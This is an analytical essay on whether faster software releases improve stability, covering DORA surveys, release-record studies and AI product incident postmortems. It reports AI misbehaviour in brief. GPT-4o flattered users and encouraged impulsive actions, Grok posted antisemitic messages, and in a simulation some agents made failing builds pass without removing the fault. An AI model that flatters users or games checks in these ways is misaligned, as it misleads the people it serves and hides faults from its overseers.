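DORA's 2024 results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. The slowest teams clearly had room to improve on both speed and stability. The elite teams may be near a frontier, but we can't tell from the survey because it doesn't record what would happen if they went even faster.

A frontier lab could be in both positions at once. Its app developers probably already have good automation and little inefficiency left to remove. Its methods for testing what a new model can do are younger, so better tools might make that testing both faster and more thorough, but until the lab has them, a shorter test period means less testing.

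### Teams that disappear and teams that slow down

A survey reaches only teams that still exist, so its results can suffer from survivorship bias. If working fast causes some badly run teams to fail before they can be surveyed, the fast teams that remain will look unusually sound.

Another invented example shows how large this effect can be. It starts with 100 fast teams and 100 slow ones, and 40 teams in each group are fragile, so speed and fragility are unrelated. Over the next few years, 30 of the fragile fast teams each have a disastrous release and shut down, while all the slow teams survive. A survey then finds that 10 of the 70 remaining fast teams (14%) are fragile, compared with 40% of the slow teams. Speed appears to protect teams, even though it caused 30 of them to fail.

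This can happen even if no teams disappear. Suppose the 30 fragile teams survive their disasters, but their managers respond by adding review boards and monthly release dates. The fast group is still 14% fragile, while the slow group now has 130 teams, of which 70 (54%) are fragile. Here failure caused slowness, but a survey taken at one moment would show the same pattern if slowness had caused failure. This seems at least as likely as teams collapsing, because adding approvals is a common response to a bad outage.

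Price, who defends the claim that speed is safe, acknowledges a survivorship problem. Price observes that the companies that write about their deployment practices are the ones that lasted long enough to do so, and that nobody has the post-mortems of startups that invested heavily in automated delivery and then ran out of money. This mainly casts doubt on whether frequent deployment is good business. Survivorship could create the correlation between speed and stability only if unreliable fast companies disappeared more often than unreliable slow ones. Slow companies also go out of business, sometimes because a competitor shipped first, and if the unreliable ones among them disappear more often than unreliable fast companies, survivorship would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

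Neither Price nor Jones gives a figure for such losses. DORA can't get one from its surveys because it doesn't go back to the same teams to see which have disappeared. The median application in its 2025 survey was eight years old, so its sample leans towards survivors.

A rough calculation suggests that vanished teams alone don't explain the gap. Assume that fast and slow teams start with the same mix of sound and fragile teams, and that all the fragile fast teams disappear while the fragile slow ones remain. Assume also that 5% of sound teams' deployments fail, the rate for the elite group in 2024. For the slow group to average 40%, as the lowest group did, at least 37% of teams would have to be fragile, even if all their deployments failed. If 55% of their deployments failed, which is more believable, 70% of teams would have to be fragile. That would mean 70 of every 100 fast teams had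 vanished, which would be hard to miss. Smaller losses could still account for part of the gap, and so could teams that slowed down after failing.

Price responds to doubts about who answers the surveys by arguing that the correlation has held for ten years running, which is harder to dismiss than a single survey. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that recurs every year. The surveys miss failed teams and rely on volunteers, and neither problem changes much from one survey to the next.

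### What respondents know and who they are

The same person reports both how fast the team is and how often it fails. Someone proud of the team might give answers that are too favourable on both, and someone fed up with it might do the reverse, so mood alone could create a correlation. Researchers call this common method variance. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* illustrates it with a survey that asks people whether they are smart and whether they often work out. People with a high opinion of themselves would tend to say yes to both, so the answers could correlate even if exercise doesn't make people smarter.

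The article relies heavily on polling for Engprax, a software auditing firm founded by the engineer Junade Ali, a prominent critic of DORA. In that polling, 94% of software engineers rated their own job performance as average or above. Ali has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Engprax sells audits and DORA gives managers a free way to assess their teams. The figure is also weaker evidence against self-reported data than it sounds, because it includes everyone who chose "average" and because rating one's own performance is a vaguer task than saying whether the team deploys weekly or monthly. More worrying for the failure rate, 75% of the engineers who had spoken up about something at work said they faced retaliation. People who have learned to keep quiet about problems may do so in a questionnaire too. DZone adds that a team's survey results often get worse as the team improves,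 because its members feel safer reporting failures.

Jones makes the simpler objection that respondents may not know the answers. Jones asked hundreds of people for software data, found that most didn't have any, and suspects that the answers in the early surveys were guesses. Random guesses, however, would make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Guessing can create a false correlation only if people guess in a consistent direction, for instance by assuming that a team that releases every day must be well run. That assumption has probably become more common since DORA began to publicise its findings.

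DORA has several replies. Forsgren's 2016 slides list tests for common method variance. DeBellis told DX that the team tests questions in advance and excludes people who appear to have answered in bad faith. He conceded that the items on deployment frequency and failure rate are tricky because they are "just ranges". He therefore groups the teams by four methods and has more confidence when three agree. Agreement shows that the groups don't depend on one technique, but all four methods use the same answers, so any bias in the answers would affect them all.

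The surveys themselves contain better evidence that mood isn't the main cause, because respondents evidently do tell speed and failures apart. If they simply rated their teams as good or bad, the change failure rate would closely match the speed measures, and the middle groups in 2024 would not have come out of order.

Another difficulty is that each respondent stands for a whole team. DORA's 2024 report defends this leap as reasonable because people who do something are more likely to be on teams that do it too, but it also says that "the noise here is pretty loud".

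The open invitation may also distort the sample. It spreads from person to person, which Harvey calls snowball sampling in DX's *An Inside Look at DORA*, so DevOps enthusiasts are more likely to see and answer it. A sample full of enthusiasts could create the correlation only if the survey missed the teams that contradict it, such as a slow, dependable team that maintains an old payroll system and has never heard of DORA. The survey surely misses some of these teams, but not all, since two of the 2025 profiles were stable without being fast.

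### A failure rate that falls when the count rises

Even if every respondent had perfect records, the change failure rate could mislead because it is a share of all deployments. A team can lower it by adding deployments that are unlikely to fail. For example, a team that deploys 20 times a month and has four failures has a rate of 20%. If it also starts releasing 80 trivial text corrections separately each month, and none of them fails, its rate falls to 4% over 100 deployments, but its users still suffer four failures.

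Splitting work into pieces has a similar effect. If a team makes ten changes in one release and one of them is faulty, its failure rate is 100%. If it releases the ten changes separately, the rate is 10%, even though the same fault reaches the same users. Smaller releases may still help, since their faults are easier to find and reverse, but the fall from 100% to 10% doesn't measure that benefit. Repairs also count as deployments. If a team makes ten planned deployments, sees five fail and ships a repair for each, it has made 15 deployments, so its failure rate falls from 50% to 33% and its deployment frequency rises by half.

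DORA uses the number of deployments both to measure deployment frequency and as the denominator of the failure rate. Some negative relationship between the two would therefore appear even if fast and slow teams broke things equally often. The newer rework rate doesn't solve this. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* defines it as a ratio of deployments too.

This matters a lot for AI labs, where AI now writes much of the code. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, according to a company post quoted in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). Merging a change is not the same as deploying it, but if a lab's deployments also grew twelvefold while its serious incidents doubled, its failure rate would fall by five-sixths.

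Counting incidents per month, or the hours that users lose to them, would avoid the problem. Records from a team's own systems would help with that, though they have weaknesses too. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) reports that Forsgren and Kersten want companies to use surveys and system data together, since a survey can reveal gaps in the automatic records. They add that neither will be reliable if managers use the results to punish teams. Harvey gave DX an example of how people game a target for lead time. Lead time is measured only from when a developer commits a change, so the developer waits to commit until the work is ready.

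### Data that outsiders cannot check

Researchers with access to the individual answers could test several of these explanations. They could compare fast and slow teams in companies of the same size, or check whether people recruited through survey panels show the same pattern as volunteers. But DORA does not publish its raw data. HackerNoon's *Bye Bye DORA Flaws of the State of DevOps Reports* contrasts this with the British Polling Council, whose members must release complete data tables within two working days of publishing research. The comparison is a little unfair, because that rule binds only the council's members, but complete tables would have answered many of the critics' questions.

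Jones complained of not having seen the data or questions behind the early surveys, and suggested that the performance levels reflect Google's business interests, since a company that runs online services for a whole country needs to deploy constantly and recover fast. Those interests may explain why DORA chose these measures, but they are not evidence that anyone adjusted the results. The first surveys also came before Google bought DORA.

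No new survey will settle the matter soon. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reported in September that DORA would run no annual survey in 2026 and was turning towards qualitative and observational research. (Circei runs Waydev, which sells engineering metrics.) The 2024 and 2025 questions are still public, as the journalist Jennifer Riggins pointed out to Coelho, so another organisation could ask them again. It would learn much more by following up with the same teams a year later, including those that had since slowed down or closed.

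## What release records and sudden changes in speed add

Unlike the DORA surveys, release logs, crash reports and bug databases don't depend on a respondent's memory or mood, and some go back far enough to follow one organisation as it speeds up. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared versions of the Firefox browser from before and after its maker, Mozilla, moved to a new release every six weeks. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) followed a social network and a currency-trading firm that put small changes into live use as soon as they were ready. *Releasing Fast and Slow* (Kula, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) compared fast and slow teams within ING, a Dutch bank. *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues,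 2015) studied open-source projects that adopted continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests every proposed change.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khomh and colleagues | 36 versions of Firefox, 2010–2011 | 25 versions on the old schedule, 11 on the new | Bugs and crashes in users' browsers |
| Savor and colleagues | Over a million commits at Facebook, 2008–2014; over 20,000 deployments at OANDA, 2010–2014 | Each company over time | Over 4,750 logged failures at Facebook; OANDA kept no such log |
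| Kula and colleagues | 611 teams at ING, with code measurements from 190 | Release cycles of up to three weeks against longer ones | Measurements of the code, but no production failures |
| Vasilescu and colleagues | 246 projects, 42 of them for quality | The year before adoption and the year after | Bug reports from developers and from users |

### Failures when one organisation speeds up

Before March 2011, Mozilla took about a year to produce each major version of Firefox. It then moved to a faster schedule, and Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two schedules in bugs reported per day or crashes per day. This is useful evidence that releasing more often did no obvious harm, because daily counts, unlike the change failure rate, aren't divided by the number of releases.

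Some things got worse. The typical crash came after six minutes of use on the new schedule, compared with eleven on the old one. Developers fixed bugs in a median of 6 days, down from 16, but they fixed a smaller share of them. They fixed at least half of the reported bugs in almost every version on the old schedule, but in none on the new one. A Mozilla engineer explained that the harder bugs now slipped to later releases. The shorter fix time may therefore partly reflect which bugs developers chose to fix.

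Users didn't necessarily receive the repairs sooner either. *The impact of switching to a rapid release cycle* examined 72,114 reports of Firefox issues and found that, once developers had dealt with an issue, the change took a median of 50 days longer to reach a release on the new schedule. A team can therefore raise its deployment frequency while finished changes wait longer to be released.

Under the new schedule, Mozilla tested each version of Firefox for at least 18 weeks, in three stages with roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before releasing it to more than 100 million. It could release a version every six weeks because it worked on several at once. Firefox's experience therefore doesn't support an AI lab cutting the testing of each model to a few days so that it can release more often.

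Other changes at Mozilla make it hard to isolate the effect of Firefox's faster releases. Mozilla started projects to reduce crashes and memory use at around the same time, and the number of active developers rose from 145 a month to 227. It had also been shipping minor updates every four weeks on the old schedule, so the change was smaller than going from one release a year to one every six weeks. With only 11 versions on the new schedule, a moderate change in the number of bugs could also have gone undetected. The study supports the claim that a project can release more often without an obvious rise in failures, but it does not show that releasing more often reduces them.

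Facebook's records give stronger support. Between 2008 and 2014, its development staff grew about 20-fold and its code about 50-fold. Savor and colleagues found that the number of critical failures stayed almost constant regardless of how many deployments the company made. In their trend lines, each additional 10,000 deployments a month was associated with about 4 more critical failures a month, 13 more of medium severity and 61 more of low severity.

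But Facebook changed in many other ways in those years. About 5% of its engineers worked on the tools that made continuous deployment possible, and managers put more emphasis on quality as the product matured. Savor and colleagues, three of whom worked at the two companies, say they can only hypothesise about the causes. They conclude that continuous deployment "does not inhibit" quality, which is weaker than saying it improves quality.

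The same records also show a trade-off. Facebook's longer record looks both fast and stable, but from about January 2009 to July 2010 its developers shipped much more code per person and the number of urgent repairs rose. The company then gave up some productivity to improve quality.

A change at OANDA, a currency-trading firm, could have provided a better test. In 2012 the firm replaced its senior managers with people who preferred traditional development methods, and the average number of deployments fell by 23%, although the engineering team stayed largely the same. If slower release makes software less stable, failures should have risen, but Savor and colleagues report the effect on output and not on failures.

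OANDA also supplied its trading system to banks that refused continuous updates, so the same software was released on two schedules. Each release for the banks contained thousands of changes, and when one failed, engineers had more trouble finding the cause. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers went unfixed for months. This comparison favours frequent release and holds the product nearly constant. However, it relies on the experience of people who had built the faster process, and it gives no failure counts for the two versions.

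### Testing and release speed

Kula and colleagues compared teams within ING, which shared an employer, a delivery system and similar levels of experience. They classed the 433 teams that released at least every three weeks as fast and 178 as slow. Automated tests covered a median of 68% of code branches (the alternative paths a program can take) in the fast releases, compared with 49% in the slow ones. The fast releases also broke fewer coding rules and had slightly simpler code.

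These measurements support part of DORA's theory, since they come from the code itself and link fast release with better testing. Kula and colleagues had no data on quality as users experienced it, so they couldn't show that fast teams had fewer failures. They also warn that the fast teams may have been working on software that was easier to release.

In the accompanying survey of 461 ING staff, many developers said that smaller releases were easier to review, but many also said that deadline pressure led to poor design choices. They concentrated their testing on new and high-risk features and spent less time writing regression tests, which check that old features still work. Mozilla's testers seem to have made a similar choice. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* analysed 312,502 Firefox test runs, and Kula and colleagues summarise its finding as testing that had a narrower scope but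 examined the riskiest features more deeply. They also cite research that found no higher rate of security vulnerabilities in Firefox after the switch to rapid releases.

Speed at ING depended on the capacity to check releases. A central department ran the security tests, and developers said its delays held up their releases. Only 19% of fast teams delivered at least three-quarters of their releases on time, compared with 32% of slow teams, although the fast teams' delays were shorter.

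Vasilescu and colleagues studied testing more directly. After projects adopted continuous integration, they merged about 20% more changes from core developers each month, with other factors held constant. Core developers reported 48% more bugs, probably because the automatic tests were finding faults, though there could also have been more faults to find. The number of bugs reported by users did not change significantly.

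Vasilescu and colleagues conclude that the extra output did not come at the expense of quality, but their data from 42 projects can't rule out a substantial rise in users' bug reports. They estimate an 18% increase, and the standard error gives a plausible range from 21% fewer reports to 76% more. The study is also about testing and merging, which are practices behind fast delivery, so it is only indirect evidence about release frequency.

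Teams can install a testing service without using it well. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) describes earlier research on "Continuous Integration Theater", in which projects adopt the service but neglect frequent commits or automated tests. Humble made the same complaint about slow approval boards. A lab with an impressive automated pipeline may still test very little.

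### The successes that remain

These studies also have survivorship problems. Vasilescu and colleagues found 918 active projects that used the testing service Travis-CI, but studied only the 246 that used it consistently and had a long enough history before and after adopting it. They had good reason to, since a project that tests one change in ten is weak evidence about continuous integration. But their results would miss any project that adopted the service, ran into trouble and abandoned it.

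Savor and colleagues chose two companies that had made continuous deployment work, so their study shows that it can succeed but not how often it does. This is less of a problem at ING, because the bank encouraged all its teams to speed up and researchers could also study those that hadn't managed it. However, the code measurements come only from teams that ran the analysis tool with every release, and those teams may be more disciplined than the others.

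A serious failure nearly turned OANDA from a fast company into a slow one. After several successful years, one bad release cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Automated tests had detected the fault, but engineers ignored the warning because the tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers first wanted to add approvals and a separate testing team, but the engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead. If the managers had gone ahead, a later survey might have counted OANDA as a slow company that had suffered a serious failure.

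### AI coding tools raise the rate of change

AI coding tools offer another test, because they have sharply increased how much code developers write and companies adopted them at different times. The test doesn't isolate speed, since the tools also affect the size and content of each change.

DORA's researchers estimated in 2024 that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Faster delivery alone cannot explain the lower stability in both years, because throughput also fell in 2024. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* notes that DORA itself suggested that AI leads teams to make larger changes.

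The 2024 respondents also said that AI had improved the quality of their code, but people can misjudge these tools. In a randomised trial described in the same paper, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) avoids that problem by using activity records from 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its staggered difference-in-differences design compares firms that adopt AI tools at different times. If one firm adopts a tool in March and another in September, the second firm's records for the months between show what might have happened at the first without the tool. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because the time a firm spends on legal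 approval, security checks and trials probably has little to do with how fast it is growing.

They found that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 23%. Yet the number of tasks that firms completed and put into production did not rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. The bottleneck was code review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

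Others have also found larger gains in writing software than in releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 developers, estimated that AI tools, including autonomous agents, increased commits by a cumulative 180% but releases by only 30%. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites records of 28 million automated build and test runs, which show intense activity on side versions of the code but a flat or falling flow of changes into the main version. It also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, who said of the company's coding product that by June 2026 writing code rarely slowed the team down, and verification, review and security had become the bottlenecks.

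The effect on failures in live use is less clear. Chen and Stratton's main results concern output and review. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied their data, wrote of an earlier version of the study that "code quality doesn't seem to be suffering". Jellyfish sells software for managing engineering teams, so it is not neutral, but its remark could be true despite the rise in revisions if reviewers are catching the additional faults. Records collected in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* fit this explanation. In a sample of 567 pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, project maintainers merged 84%, but 45% of those needed human revision.

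The review queue that frustrates a manager may therefore be protecting users, but it doesn't catch everything. In a much larger sample of commits written by AI, 23% of the problems the AI introduced were still in the latest version of the code, though most were untidy code rather than faults. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software but worked longer hours and had to fix problems after release.

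According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the increase in code changes led Spotify, the music-streaming company, to review quality and reliability controls across its engineering organisation. It strengthened its checks, with changes to testing, monitoring and its capacity to roll back bad releases. This is a company's account of its own response, so it can't show how many failures there would have been otherwise. But Spotify evidently did not expect a higher rate of change alone to make its systems stable.

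### What happens when review fills up

A small increase in code can cause a large delay because queues grow quickly as they approach capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time from submission to the end of review is:

- Time in days = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes arriving per day)

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive. The average change takes half a day, including the wait. If arrivals rise by 23%, as Chen and Stratton found for pull requests, 9.84 changes arrive each day and the average time rises to more than six days. At 10 or more a day, the backlog keeps growing. Most real teams have several reviewers and some slack, but their delays rise in the same way when the slack runs out.

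The team must then accept the delay, add review capacity or review each change less carefully. If it reviews less carefully, its lead time and deployment frequency will recover, but more faults will reach users. A chart of delivery speed would show the same recovery if the team had improved its review process.

Mamdouh Alenezi's *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* traces these effects by simulating a team of eight developers over a year. The results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real teams, but they show how the parts could interact. AI-generated code shortened lead time only where reviewers had spare capacity. Where testing and review were weak, the team appeared faster because it deployed more often, but all the extra deployments were unplanned repairs.

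The simulation also separates AI that writes code from AI agents that work on other stages, such as repairing failed builds and responding to incidents. The agents raised deployment frequency by 31–34% and cut recovery time by 29–38%. However, an agent can get a failing build to pass without removing the underlying fault. In the team with strong testing, the agents let more faults reach production because they hid some that the tests would have stopped.

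The records and the simulation suggest that adding speed without a matching increase in capacity to check the work does not necessarily bring stability. This is evidence against reading the DORA findings to mean that speed itself protects stability, but it is consistent with Humble's view that the practices protect it. On this evidence, the stability of Anthropic's products after its surge in merged code changes depends on whether testing and review kept up.

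### DORA's reply: AI as an amplifier

DORA explains the rise in instability by arguing that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses an organisation already has. A team with good tests and spare reviewing capacity can turn faster coding into faster delivery, while a team without them gets more failures. On this view, the instability results from existing weaknesses and is not an argument against speed.

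The idea fits much of the record. Facebook spent heavily on deployment tools as its output grew, and Spotify reviewed its controls. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* reports that one team improved on every measure after adopting AI. The team deployed more often, and its change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. But the study covered only 42 changes. If about half of them came before the adoption and half after, the fall amounts to roughly one failed change.

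The simulation only partly supports the amplifier idea. AI-generated code raised the change failure rate by 7.9 percentage points in the weaker team and 1.5 points in the stronger one, so strong practices did limit the damage. But the relative increase was larger in the stronger team, at 84% compared with 34%. These figures imply that the weaker team's rate rose from about 23% to 31%, and the stronger team's from about 1.8% to 3.3%. A 3.3% failure rate may be acceptable for an online shop, but an organisation that depends on failures being very rare would care more that its rate had nearly doubled.

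Like the frontier theory from manufacturing, the amplifier idea is hard to refute because supporters can always blame hidden weaknesses. A fair test would measure each team's testing and review capacity before it adopts AI, then track its failures. The simulation suggests that researchers would need about 50 teams to detect the effect on stability, and about 400 to tell whether strong practices reduce it. Chen and Stratton's data cover 718 firms, which is the right scale for such a test, but researchers would need to match the data with records of production failures.

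## How frequent small changes reduce failures, and which AI faults fit

Humble attributes the stability of fast software teams to the practices that make them fast, and the release records mostly support that view. Whether an AI lab would get the same benefit depends on how those practices work and on the kind of fault involved.

### How each practice works

A small change is easier to check before release and easier to identify as the cause if something fails afterwards. Harvey advises teams to make every change as small as possible, since people can reason about it more easily and recover more easily if it fails. *Make small changes*, the UK Home Office's guide for its engineers, adds that when a test fails, a recent change is the likely cause, and that rolling back a small change affects only a small part of the system.

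If a release of 100 changes breaks a service, any of the 100 could be the cause, and if the fault appears only when two of them interact, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If a team releases one change at a time and watches the service after each, the latest change is the likely cause of a failure. Reversing that change should end the failure even if older code is also involved, because the service worked before it.

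This advantage disappears if the fault takes a while to show. A team that deploys four times a day and notices a fault after two weeks has 56 deployments to search, which may be no easier than searching one large fortnightly release.

Automated tests stop many faults before release. A test runs the software on a fixed input and compares the result with the correct answer. Most ordinary software gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a test that exposes a fault once will expose it again whenever the fault returns, with almost no extra work. But somebody has to think of the fault before they can write a test for it.

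Staged release limits how many people are affected by a fault that the tests missed. Engineers release the change to a small "canary" group first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service has a million users and a fault affects one in 1,000 of them. A full release would affect 1,000 people, while a 1% trial would affect about 10. But a small trial can miss rarer faults. If a fault affects one user in 50,000, a trial group of 10,000 will most likely include nobody affected by it.

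Monitoring reveals faults once a change is live. Google's Barnes gives the example of a safety filter whose blocking rate jumps from 5% to 10%, which probably means something has changed. Engineers can then end the failure by rolling back to the last working version, even before they understand the cause.

Frequent release also gives a team practice. *Q: What do DevOps people mean when they talk about small batches?* describes a company whose operations team proposed monthly releases, which horrified colleagues who thought every month would be "hell month". The team reasoned that people always find an excuse not to automate a job they rarely do. Fewer infrastructure changes would also build up between releases, so a break would be easier to fix.

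However, teams have a sound reason for large releases. DORA's *Working in small batches* identifies it as the fixed work of handing off changes. If every release takes 40 hours of manual work, shipping 100 changes together takes 24 minutes per change instead of 40 hours. Small releases become practical only once automation has reduced this fixed work, so a manager who orders daily releases before then will mostly create extra work.

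### Five conditions for the benefit

Each practice works only under certain circumstances. Together they imply five conditions, which follow from the mechanisms and not from DORA's survey data:

1. **The change can be divided.** The team can split it into parts and judge each part separately. Otherwise there is no small batch to release.
2. **Failure shows quickly.** Tests, trial users or monitoring reveal the fault before many other changes arrive.
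3. **The change can be undone.** Restoring the earlier version restores the earlier behaviour.
4. **Harm before repair is bounded.** Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches, but not how badly it can hurt each of them.
5. **Whoever sets the pace bears the cost.** A team that has to repair its own bad releases has a reason to slow down or test more.

The last condition is easy to overlook because software companies often meet it without trying. When the service breaks, their customers complain or leave, and their engineers have to fix it. Even inside a company, the link between causing failures and dealing with them can weaken. Harvey warns that making separate teams responsible for separate metrics leads to finger-pointing. If developers answer only for speed and operations staff only for outages, the developers can keep speeding up while operations staff deal with the resulting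 failures.

### More failures, but less time in failure

DORA's 2024 figures show how much the benefit depends on quick repair. DORA reports that elite teams deployed 182 times as often as low performers, with one eighth of the failure rate, so they had about 23 times as many failed deployments. But they recovered from each failure 2,293 times faster, so their total time in failure was about 1% of the low performers' (22.75 ÷ 2,293 = 0.0099).

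Two imaginary teams that match these ratios make the result easier to picture:

| | Low performer | Elite team |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments a year | 8 | 1,456 |
| Change failure rate | 40% | 5% |
| Failed deployments a year | 3.2 | 72.8 |
| Recovery time for each failure | 16 days | 10 minutes |
| Total time in failure | 51 days | 12 hours |

The elite team is better for an online shop because 73 brief interruptions a year cause less trouble than 51 days of faulty service. Customers who can't pay during an interruption can pay ten minutes later.

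The comparison changes if a failure does lasting harm the moment it happens. Suppose each failure does a fixed amount of permanent harm, plus a further amount for every hour until repair:

- Total harm = number of failures × (permanent harm + hourly harm × hours to repair)

With the numbers in the table, the two teams do equal harm when a failure's permanent harm equals about 17 hours of its hourly harm. The elite team does less harm than the low performer when the permanent harm is smaller than that, and more when it is larger. If all the harm is permanent and immediate, as when a release exposes customers' medical records, repair time doesn't matter and the elite team does 23 times as much harm as the low performer.

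This assumes that the average failure is equally bad for both teams. The elite team's failures are probably less severe, since a small change usually has less in it that can go wrong. But a small change can still do a lot of damage. The bad release at OANDA cost the firm a significant sum within seconds.

The multiples are also rough because they are based on answer bands. On a reading less favorable to the elite team, it deploys four times a day and takes a full hour to recover, while the low performer deploys twice a year and recovers in a week. The elite team then has 91 times as many failures but spends about 54% as much time in failure as the low performer, so its advantage is about a factor of two instead of a hundred.

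The figures also don't describe any actual team. They combine the typical answers of two groups, and the teams that deploy most often in a group may not have its typical failure rate. DORA presents the groups as inspiration and advises teams to focus on improving.

The calculation also does not favor the group DORA calls high performers, whose deployments failed twice as often as medium performers' did. Both groups said they recovered in less than a day, so the survey does not show that faster recovery made up for the extra failures.

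Finally, these numbers include a failure only if somebody notices it. If a fault makes a service worse for a month and nobody declares an incident, it adds nothing to the failure rate or the recovery time. Far more faults go uncounted this way in a chatbot than on a payment page, where few do.

### Five faults in AI products

AI companies have begun to publish dated accounts of their product faults, much as web companies do after an outage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Willison (2025) wrote that the account read like a good outage report, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

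Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made the models' answers worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in its coding product from the spring of 2026.

Two further incidents involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation. The following winter, xAI released an image-editing feature that people used to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

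The last column of this table is a judgement about what no repair could take back.

| Fault | Went live | First effective repair | Time live | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days | Decisions people made on its advice |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours | Copies of the posts |
| Claude's three running faults | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | 4, 2 and 4 September | 30, 8 and 9 days | Bad answers already in use |
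| Grok's sexualised images | 29 December 2025 | 9 January 2026 (partial) | 11 days | Pictures of real people |
| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | 7, 10 and 20 April | 34, 15 and 4 days | Poor code and lost working time |

### Where the software lesson holds

Repair was usually quick once engineers knew what to reverse. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on the Sunday, which removed much of the problem, and began restoring the previous model on the Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic ended it by rolling back a single setting, then added a test for unexpected characters, which should make the fault easy to catch if it returns.

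According to xAI, Grok's July outburst also came from a familiar kind of software mistake, in which an update brought back old instructions that nobody meant to use. The company removed the code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions. Humble counts exact records of every version and setting among the practices behind safe delivery, and these records are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

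Dividing a change into parts also helped engineers find a fault. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and users complained that the quality of its work had dropped. Engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and found that the word limit had reduced performance by 3% on one of their tests. They withdrew the limit four days after release. Written instructions are about as easy to divide and undo as ordinary code, so the case for small, frequent changes applies well to them.

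### Small changes that hid one another

Most of the delay came before the repair, while companies detected the fault and found its cause. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. The company closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

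The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. The share then rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Complaints increased sharply on the 29th, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such a routine change.

Something similar happened with Claude Code in 2026. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one vague decline. Two unrelated experiments made the second fault harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

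Small batches didn't prevent this confusion, as they are supposed to, because each fault took longer to recognise than the next change took to arrive. Releasing more often would have added possible causes without making the faults easier to see. Anthropic responded partly by slowing down. For changes that might make the model less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

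Fixes can also cause new faults. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips. Google's Ferreira describes the same cycle in safety work on Gemini, where fixing one behaviour causes another problem.

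### Tests that passed

All three of the best-documented incidents got past the company's checks, for different reasons.

The second Claude Code fault was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. To reduce costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it on every later turn as well. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. But a test could have caught the error, because it occurred whenever a session had been idle for long enough. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change, and Opus 4.7 found the error while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

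Other faults don't repeat reliably. With one of the 2025 faults, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If test requests had taken the same routes as users' requests in early August, a batch of 100 would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server. One poor answer in 100 would have been hard to notice, especially because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

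Small drops in quality are just as hard to confirm. Suppose one version of a model passes 70% of coding tasks and another 67%. If each version were tested on separate tasks, a lab would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. Using the same tasks for both would reduce the number. Even so, a lab that changes its model's instructions every day must either run large tests every day or accept that small drops will go undetected. An ordinary software test, by contrast, often needs to run only once.

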